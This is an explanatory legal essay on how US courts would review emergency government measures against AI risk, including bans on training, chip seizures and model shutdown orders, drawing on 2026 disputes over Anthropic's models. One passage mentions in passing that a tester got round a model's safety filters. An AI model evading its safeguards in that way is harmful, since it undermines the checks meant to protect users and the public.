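# Judicial review of drastic executive action taken in response to AI risk: standards, precedents and limits

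## Emergency action against AI and the questions a court would ask

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government act is lawful. In principle, a judge's view of whether the act is wise should not affect the ruling. She may strike down an order she thinks sensible because the official who signed it had no power to do so. Companies routinely use judicial review to challenge tax demands, refused permits and import bans. They would certainly use it against a government that banned the training of advanced AI, seized the computers it runs on, or told them to switch off a working model.

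The US government issued an order close to that last kind in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time export controls had restricted access to an AI model.

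### Where the power comes from

In US law, every order that binds a private company needs a source of legal authority. Sometimes that source is the Constitution. Article II makes the president commander in chief, and Abraham Lincoln relied on it when he blockaded Southern ports in the Civil War and spent money that Congress had not approved. Far more often the source is an ordinary statute that officials can use without an emergency, such as the export control law behind the June 2026 order. The third source is an emergency statute, which grants powers that can be used only after the executive declares or finds an emergency. Franklin Roosevelt used one of these, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to close every bank in the country in March 1933. The best-known modern statute of this kind is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings in property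 in which foreigners have an interest.

Since 1976 the National Emergencies Act has set a light procedure for declaring an emergency. The president must formally declare it, send the declaration to Congress and publish it. Section 1631, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1631*, also requires the president to name the specific laws he means to use before anyone uses them. Congress can end the emergency, but since 1985 this has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and renewal takes only a notice.

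The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency". This became an issue in court in 2019, when states and campaign groups sued over President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the southern border, arguing that no emergency existed (Congressional Research Service, *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act*, 2019). Presidents have used this latitude freely. More than 40 declared emergencies were in effect in October 2025, according to Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025).

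A declaration only lets the president use particular statutes, each with its own conditions, and by itself gives him no power over anyone. As Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* recounts, President Biden based his plan to forgive student loans on a law from the years after September 11, which he activated using the existing COVID-19 emergency. The Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2023 because the law did not authorize cancelling the debts; the reality of the pandemic was not at issue. A president who declared an AI emergency now would face the same difficulty, because Congress wrote the available statutes for other dangers.

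### Three measures to test the law on

"Drastic action" is too vague to test against legal rules, so three specific measures stand in for it from here on.

- A **licensing ban** is an executive order forbidding anyone to train an AI model above a set amount of computing power without a government licence.
- A **compute seizure** is the government taking control of a company's AI chips or data centres.
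- A **shutdown order** is a command to a company to stop running a model it has already deployed, or to withdraw access to it.

The licensing ban, the seizure and the shutdown order differ in ways that matter to a judge. The ban applies to everyone and concerns things nobody has done yet. The seizure takes property from a specific owner. The shutdown order removes a product people already use, so its users will object as well as the company.

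*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for giving governments these powers and proposes a specific regime. Governments would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade, and each state would let its rivals verify its compliance with all of these measures. Existing models could keep running, since Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

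This proposal is harsher than a licensing ban because it prohibits anything above the threshold rather than requiring a permit. Moving the chips is a compute seizure, or something close to one, depending on how much control the owners keep. Shutdown orders play little part unless somebody trains a dangerous model anyway.

The emphasis is on training because a model is harder to control once it has been trained. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability then available, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted. Better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year,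 so any computing threshold has to keep falling. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

For now, the paper asks for measures milder than a halt: chip tracking, capability reporting, work on monitoring technology, and diplomacy. But a government that followed its argument for early action as far as a ban would go to court having chosen to act on less evidence than it could have had by waiting.

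Some in the industry want the government to have a version of this power. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein noted that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

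Groups across the political spectrum share the worry behind that condition. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objected that the government had used export controls selectively against a firm it disliked, with no published criteria. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the left-leaning Brennan Center, found the same episode unpredictable and pointed out that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to test models and perhaps license them. The conservative Heritage Foundation has complained for years that presidents of both parties use emergency powers to get what they could not get otherwise.

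Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raises a more general version of this fear. He argues that the main restraint on emergency powers in the past was that emergencies, such as wars and depressions, ended. AI may give hostile states a permanent means of attack, and so give presidents a permanent reason to use those powers. In the lecture, he imagines an AI-driven attack on the power grid that is over in 48 hours, while the network surveillance the president ordered in response continues.

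Much of this criticism is about who would hold the power and under what standards, more than whether the power should exist. The Brennan Center itself wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt a release. Courts are one of the few places where a president can be held to standards he or she does not want, so the details of review matter to people on both sides.

### What a court asks, and in what order

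If a company sues over one of the three measures, the court has six questions to consider, though it may stop at any one that settles the case. Judges prefer to decide a case on a statute when doing so lets them avoid ruling on the Constitution.

A court first asks whether it can hear the case. The company must show a real injury that a judgment could remedy and a law that lets it sue. The dispute must also still be live, so if the government withdraws a shutdown order partway through, the court may dismiss the case as moot. A developer whose model has been shut down will usually meet these requirements, but a customer of that developer will find it harder.

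A court would next ask whether the legislature gave the executive the power to act. Of the three measures, a licensing ban looks the most open to challenge here, because it would set up a whole system of regulation, and in June 2026 the Brennan Center could point to no independent AI licensing body that Congress had created. The wording of a statute can also matter a great deal. Much of the argument about the June order was about whether sending a reply to a foreign user counts as "exporting" the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judged the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

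If the executive has the power it claims, the court next examines the alleged danger. Officials must usually have some evidence for their claims and sound reasoning that connects the evidence to the order. In AI cases, the two sides may well agree on what happened but disagree about how much it matters. In June, for example, both sides accepted that a tester had got round Fable's safety filters, but one called the result grave and the other called it minor.

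A measure that passes these tests can still fail if the stated danger was a pretext. A court may strike down a measure meant to punish a critic even if the government had proper authority and the risk was plausible.

A court would next ask whether the action violates the rights of the people affected. In the United States, the rights at issue would likely be the First Amendment right to free speech and the Fifth Amendment rights to fair procedure and to compensation for property the government takes. Canadian, British and European courts address much of this question through proportionality, a structured test that weighs a measure's aim and necessity against its restriction of rights.

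The last question, often argued first in practice, is what the court should order while the case is pending. A lawsuit can take years, so a company will immediately ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the government's action until the court decides. In a challenge to a shutdown order, the ruling on that request may largely settle the dispute, because a model kept off the market for a year will be obsolete when it returns. The government can reply that, if it is right about the danger, all the harm the order was meant to prevent may happen during a year of continued operation.

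### Deference and levels of scrutiny

Two ideas govern how hard a court pushes on these questions.

Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's own view of the facts or the law. It can be very strong, but other considerations can outweigh it. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court largely accepted the president's judgment that barring travellers from several mostly Muslim countries served national security. Rozenshtein traces such deference to the Civil War and thinks that courts defer almost automatically once the government says "national security" and "emergency" together. There are famous exceptions, such as *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

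Levels of scrutiny are the US scale of strictness for limits on rights. There are three.

Under rational basis review, the government needs only a reasonable connection between the measure and a legitimate aim, and it nearly always wins. The Supreme Court used this test in 1955 to uphold an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a measure that does not restrict much more than necessary. The Court applied a test of this kind in 1989 when it upheld New York City's control of sound volume at concerts in Central Park. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling aim and a measure narrowly designed to achieve it. The Court used this test in 2011 to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

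A court reviewing an AI shutdown order would have to decide how strong the government's justification must be (scrutiny) and how far to trust the agency's own account (deference), and the two could conflict sharply. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that no narrower measure, such as blocking one dangerous kind of request, would be enough. A deferential judge would be inclined to take the agency's word for it. The outcome may depend on whether scrutiny or deference prevails, which the general definitions do not settle.

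### Where matters stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of a shutdown order based on AI risk. A suit by Legion, a company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, might have produced such a ruling. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the Fable and Mythos order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks after imposing them, FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reported, and no decision in Legion's case is known.

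The nearest thing to a precedent is an August 2026 decision by Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the president had told federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Lin held that these actions were unlawful retaliation for speech. She accepted that the government is "certainly owed deference" on national security, as quoted in CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had alleged that the supplier was untrustworthy. The case did not raise the question of whether the model was too dangerous for anyone to run, so the ruling offers only indirect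 help with it.

The executive has since created no body that could impose any of the three measures by itself. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (An executive order five days earlier had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted at the launch that Trump had not said what powers it would have. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the clock, and agreed to commission a report on AI risk, but discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists among the charter's items whether laboratories should have a legal duty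 to report security breaches, which suggests that the Force does not already have the power to compel such reports.

Its leaders have sometimes written as if they could give orders. In October they warned AI companies that delayed notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". The results so far look like negotiation. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House listed what six companies had agreed to do, including hiring outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. In the version of the list carried by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), one item was something the companies "will aim" to do. Trump has called the accord behind these promises "morally binding".

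The Force is still relevant to a court. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, whose agencies have powers over companies. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has also set up a separate task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate its own civil and criminal enforcement involving AI. If the Force's work leads to a binding order, an official with legal authority will have to issue it, and the company subject to the order will sue over that official's powers.

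## Whether a court can hear the challenge

Before a judge can examine an official's powers, the company has to defeat arguments that the court should not hear the case. In a challenge to a shutdown order, most of these arguments would narrow the lawsuit but not end it. The government is most likely to avoid review entirely if it withdraws the order before the court rules, or if it never issues one and relies on pressure instead.

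### Standing, and the customer who sued

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a judgment can remedy. A developer that clearly has standing may still not want to sue. Anthropic did not join the suit over the June 2026 order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the suit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate, which leaves its customers to bring the case.

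In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said that standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government has regulated someone other than the plaintiff. The plaintiff then has to show how that party's response to the regulation caused the harm.

Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June, was about as well placed to bring a challenge as a customer can be. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that it claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), its chief executive later swore that two of his engineers were working with the model when they lost access without notice, and that he had four large projects of his own under way. Legion tunes its software to the behaviour of each model, so switching takes weeks.

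Causation was the weaker point, because Anthropic had gone further than the order required and the government could have blamed the company for Legion's American users losing access. But Legion's developers, apart from Rothrock, work from Canada, and The Next Web described the team as including Canadian nationals, whom the order covered directly. Anthropic also had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so a general shutdown was a predictable result of the order.

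The Supreme Court has accepted predictable effects of this kind as grounds for standing. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California emission rules that bound only carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would mean less fuel sold. Legion probably had standing on that reasoning. Its customers probably did not, since Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable.

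No judge decided the point. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Legion got its access back after eighteen days and dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

### When the government withdraws the order first

If Legion had continued its suit, it would have faced the argument that the case was moot. A court must dismiss a moot case, according to a federal appeals opinion published by FindLaw. The U.S. government (2026) argued in July that an unrelated suit was moot, citing a 2020 Supreme Court decision about New York City's limits on transporting handguns. The city had changed its rule while the case was pending, and the Court held that the gun owners had already received what they asked for.

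Some withdrawals are plainly final. The Federal Circuit (2026) found that a contractor had no remaining interest in a contract for a consulate in Turkey once the State Department formally cancelled the project. The withdrawal of a shutdown order is less clearly final, because the agency can reissue the order by sending a single letter.

Under the voluntary cessation rule, a defendant who stops the challenged conduct can have the case dismissed as moot only by showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Officials had taken an American off the No Fly List and stated that he would not be put back on it based on the information they then had. The Court let the case continue because the officials had not ruled out relisting him if he did the same things again.

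Judge Denise Cote reasoned similarly in October 2026, in a case about the government sharing personnel records with its cost-cutting group, DOGE. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the government pointed to DOGE's expiry and the end of its access to the records, but Cote still found no assurance that the sharing would not happen again. A court could reasonably have treated the June order the same way. According to Rothrock, the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring the models, so nobody outside the government could tell what would trigger another order.

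Under a related exception, a court can review an act that has ended if the plaintiff shows that the act was too short for a lawsuit to finish in time and that the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treats orders lasting less than two years as ordinarily too short. In 2009 it used the exception to revive a fruit company's suit over a delay in granting an export licence, even though the company had since received the licence.

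Eighteen days is well within that limit. But the June order had no expiry date, so a judge might say that such orders are short only when the government chooses to end them, and apply the voluntary cessation rule instead. Anthropic would find it easier than Legion to show that it is likely to be affected again, because it keeps releasing frontier models, while Legion would have to be relying on whichever model the government targeted next.

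Neither exception leads to a ruling if the plaintiff gets what it wanted and drops the case. A government can therefore often avoid setting a precedent by withdrawing the order before the judge rules.

### What Congress has removed from ordinary review

The usual way to challenge a federal agency is to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The APA lets a court set aside a final agency action that exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency lacked adequate reasons.

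Congress has barred most APA review of export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the export control statute from the APA's rules on public notice and comment and from its chapter on judicial review, with exceptions elsewhere in the law for certain penalty proceedings. A court therefore cannot use the APA to review whether the Commerce Department had enough evidence that a model was dangerous or considered a narrower order.

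Legion pleaded an APA violation anyway. Its best reply to section 4821 would have been that the exemption covers only functions exercised *under* the statute, and that cutting off replies to a user's prompts is not one of them. Whether the exemption applies would then depend on what counts as an export, which is disputed.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industrial production, has a narrower exemption. It frees regulations made under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which govern agency procedure, but does not list the sections on court review. An agency that used the Act to seize compute could still face a claim that it acted arbitrarily.

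The APA does not provide for review of orders that the president signs personally. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts, which had lost a seat in Congress, challenged how officials had counted overseas federal employees in the census. The Supreme Court held that the final act was the president's, and that the president is not an "agency" under the APA because Congress had not clearly said so. If a president announced a licensing ban by executive order, a developer would do better to wait for the Commerce Department to write the licensing rules and then sue the department, provided it acted under a statute without an exemption from the APA.

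Congress can also send a dispute to a particular court, which may change the result. The Pentagon relied on two statutes when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue twice. It won most of its claims in California in August 2026, including those under the APA. The other statute required a petition directly to the D.C. Circuit. That court ruled on 25 September that the defence secretary had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case.

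### The claims that survive

An APA exemption does not bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he told it he was gay. It acted under a law allowing dismissal whenever the director thought it "necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that the APA gave him no way to contest that judgment, but that he could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The Court said that Congress would have to speak very clearly to bar such a claim, and doubted whether Congress had the power to do so. Section 4821 has no wording that clearly bars constitutional claims, so a developer could still bring claims about free speech, fair procedure or an uncompensated taking.

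Claims that an official exceeded a statute are harder to bring when the law bars judicial review. They require ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review, in which the court decides only whether the official acted plainly outside the authority granted. The D.C. Circuit heard such a claim in *Dart v. United States* (1988), although the export law then in force declared the Commerce Department's decision final and unreviewable. The exporter won because officials had reversed an administrative judge's ruling in the exporter's favour when the statute let them only affirm, modify or vacate it.

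Two Supreme Court decisions have since narrowed this route. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) arose from the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, which the president had approved on the advice of a commission accused of breaking its own procedures. The Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a choice that a statute leaves to his discretion. If Congress let a president act whenever he *finds* that a model threatens national security, *Dalton* would make it very hard to argue that the finding was wrong. The developer could still try to argue that the statute grants no power over models, since the Court assumed, without deciding, that courts can review some claims that a president exceeded a statute.

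*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) sets a stricter standard for challenges to agency action. Texas and a landowner objected to a licence for storing spent nuclear fuel in the west of the state. The Court said ultra vires review is available only when an agency has acted entirely in excess of its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. It compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a last-resort long throw in American football. The Court also ruled out ultra vires review where Congress has provided another adequate way to get judicial review, or has foreclosed every other kind of review.

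Legion would have struggled to meet that test with its main argument. Harvard Law Review found it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the underlying technology, but a strained reading of the law falls well short of violating a specific prohibition. Legion had a stronger argument under an amendment to IEEPA that prohibits controls on "informational materials", although the government could reply that it had acted under the export control statute, which has no such limit.

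The August ruling for Anthropic shows how much the outcome of a challenge depends on its legal basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found under the APA that the Pentagon's designation violated the governing statute and was arbitrary, but rejected Anthropic's separate ultra vires claim. If the government had used an export control order, the APA claims would have been the ones at risk of failing.

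### Political questions and secret evidence

The government may also argue that the danger a model poses is a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that courts have no workable standard for answering. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2010, when the owners of a Sudanese factory destroyed by American missiles asked it to declare the justification for the strike false.

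A shutdown order directed at a company inside the United States is closer to the order in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned firm to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute he used put his actions beyond judicial review. The same court declined to review his finding of a threat, but it heard the firm's claim of unfair procedure and held that the firm should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. An AI developer could probably expect a court to hear similar claims about legality and fairness, but the judge would be unlikely to decide independently how dangerous the model is.

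*Ralls* did not require the government to disclose classified evidence to the challenger. Officials can often show such evidence to the judge alone, and IEEPA expressly allows this, but judges may decline to consider it. When TikTok challenged the law forcing its sale or closure, the government filed classified evidence that the company could not see, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without considering that evidence. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which excludes evidence and occasionally ends the case.

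An AI developer can test its own model, perhaps better than the government can, but secrecy would hurt the company by keeping it from knowing what to test for. Anthropic said that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

### Pressure without an order

All of this assumes that there is an order to challenge in court. In late June 2026, OpenAI agreed at the government's request, and "without any public order", to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the administration as delaying and then approving GPT-5.6, although the government's testing centre has no power to make a laboratory comply. Such an informal request is unlikely to count as final agency action,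 so the APA offers challengers little help.

The First Amendment sometimes allows a court to hear a challenge to informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up in person. A distributor stopped selling the books, the publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a New York regulator who had allegedly offered an insurer leniency if it cut ties with the National Rifle Association, and unanimously let the association's claim go forward.

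In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, the challengers lost. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, because they could not tie particular removals to particular officials and the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

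A customer cut off from an OpenAI model would probably have the same problem. AI companies stage their releases for safety and commercial reasons anyway, and a company that says it cooperated willingly would be little help in proving coercion. A documented threat from an official with power over the company would bring the case closer to *Bantam Books*. Even then, the customer would need to show that access to a model is protected speech.

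Such a document can be hard to find. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September 2026. It sought the text of a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models before release, the names of the participants, and the legal authority for the framework. The executive order that called for the framework, signed on 2 June, envisaged giving the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new model. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." A records suit at least avoids the standing problem, because an agency's refusal to hand over requested records is a sufficient injury.

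The suit has produced little so far. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in mid-September that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld in full another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). These include the seven-page framework itself, for which the government claimed exemptions including the one for classified national security information. However, a White House official had reportedly told journalists in August that the framework was unclassified.

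No ruling on the exemptions is known as of early December 2026. The government identified only one record on legal authority, a draft executive order dated 24 May, and withheld it too.

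## Whether Congress has authorised the measure

Once a court agrees to hear the case, the government must identify the source of its power. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to provide for licensing AI training runs, taking over data centres because of what they might produce, or switching off a dangerous model. Government lawyers would have to justify the measure under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, or argue that the president needs no statute. The Supreme Court rejected the latter argument when President Truman made it in 1952.

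### The steel mills

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the steelworkers' union failed to agree on a new contract. The union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to carry on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, but Congress took no action.

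The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, said that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to settle strikes. Black also held that Truman's power as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, because that decision belonged to lawmakers.

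Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the president could keep the mills open to preserve military programmes that Congress had already approved, at least until Congress had a chance to act. A president who hurriedly seized data centres and then asked Congress to ratify the seizure would be making much the same argument.

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress has done about them:

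- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own powers to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority and the result tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
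- If the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress. Several statutes already let the government take over private plants on certain conditions, and Truman had followed none of these statutes. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), then less than two years old, which allowed the government to requisition property. The government's lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

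A compute seizure with no statute behind it would be the closest modern equivalent to the steel seizure in *Youngstown*. The government's best answer would be that Congress has taken no position on AI chips, so the case belongs in the zone of twilight, where an urgent threat counts for a lot. But Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, and a developer would argue that Congress chose to withhold that power. Judges would probably be more receptive to the government if an AI system were already attacking the power grid than if officials feared what next year's model might do.

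### When Congress has gone along with a practice

President Carter fared better in court than Truman, although the statute he relied on only partly covered what he had done. After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in 1979, he used IEEPA to freeze Iran's assets in the United States. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the government to return assets to Iran, end lawsuits against Iran in American courts, and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed over $3 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant, lost its lawsuit and its hold on the Iranian assets it was relying on for payment.

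In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorised the transfer of Iranian assets. It found no such authority for suspending lawsuits against Iran, but upheld the suspension too. Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799, and Congress had built procedures around the practice instead of objecting to it. The Court took that history, together with the broad powers in IEEPA, as a sign that Congress accepted the President's action.

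Congress was silent after both the steel seizure and the suspension of claims against Iran upheld in *Dames & Moore*, but before the steel seizure it had considered granting the power to seize and refused. For AI, a government could point to a long history of controls on exporting sensitive technology, but not to a comparable history of requiring Americans to get permission before training software in the United States. *Dames & Moore* would therefore be more useful for defending a cut-off of foreign users than for defending a ban on unlicensed training. Even then its value is limited, because the Court stressed that it was deciding only the case before it.

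### Clear authority for major decisions

Presidents now usually rely on a broadly worded statute, and the dispute is about how far it reaches. In several recent cases, the Supreme Court has applied the major questions doctrine. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, the doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" when an action's breadth, novelty, or economic and political significance gives judges reason to doubt that Congress meant to allow it, so wording that could possibly cover the action is not enough.

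*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) concerned a ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had imposed across most of the country during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency relied on a 1944 law allowing regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. The ban may well have slowed infection, because evicted tenants often move in with relatives or into shelters. But the law gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court did not believe that Congress had given the agency control over landlords and tenants in the same provision.

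A few months later, *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) concerned a workplace safety agency's rule that large employers must require their staff to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The rule covered 84 million people. The agency's statute referred to "safe and healthful working conditions", and the Court held that this let it regulate only dangers of work, whereas COVID-19 was a danger of daily life. The Court left room for narrower rules, such as one for researchers who handle the virus. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, it upheld a vaccine requirement for health workers at facilities that take federal money. The requirement was a familiar kind of rule, since the government already set many safety conditions for those facilities.

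*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades, the agency had mostly considered what a plant could achieve by running more cleanly. In 2015 it based its limits partly on generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The Court accepted that the dictionary meaning of "system" could cover this, but refused to read a little-used provision as giving the agency power to reshape the country's electricity supply.

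A licensing ban under an old statute would have most of the features that troubled the Court in these cases. An agency would be using general words in a new way to decide how a whole industry may develop. A shutdown order against a single model is harder to classify, because it affects one company's product and the government could fairly say that agencies routinely order dangerous products off the market. If many businesses had come to depend on the model, the company would have a stronger argument that the order raised a major question.

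### The tariff decision

Those cases all concerned agencies and mostly domestic matters, whereas *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* concerned the president's own emergency powers and foreign trade. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three on 20 February 2026.

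IEEPA applies once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings in foreign-linked property, including "importation or exportation". The government argued that a power to regulate imports includes a power to put tariffs on them.

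Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. Five justices (Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson) joined the parts that interpret the text. The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not normally mean "tax", and that the government could not name any other statute in which it did. None of the other verbs in the list lets the president raise money. The list also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. The majority said it was not defining the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

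Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this argument, quoting Justice Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also refused to make a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose them in peacetime to Congress alone.

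Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing in IEEPA, which combine into 99 possible actions. Ninety-eight of them restrict or control foreign transactions. The government read the remaining one as a power to raise revenue, and she thought ordinary interpretation was enough to rule out that reading.

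Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought that tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports and that Congress had authorised them clearly enough. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He said the Court had never applied it there, and that Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries because it cannot foresee what they will need. He thought judges should read such statutes as written, without a presumption against the president.

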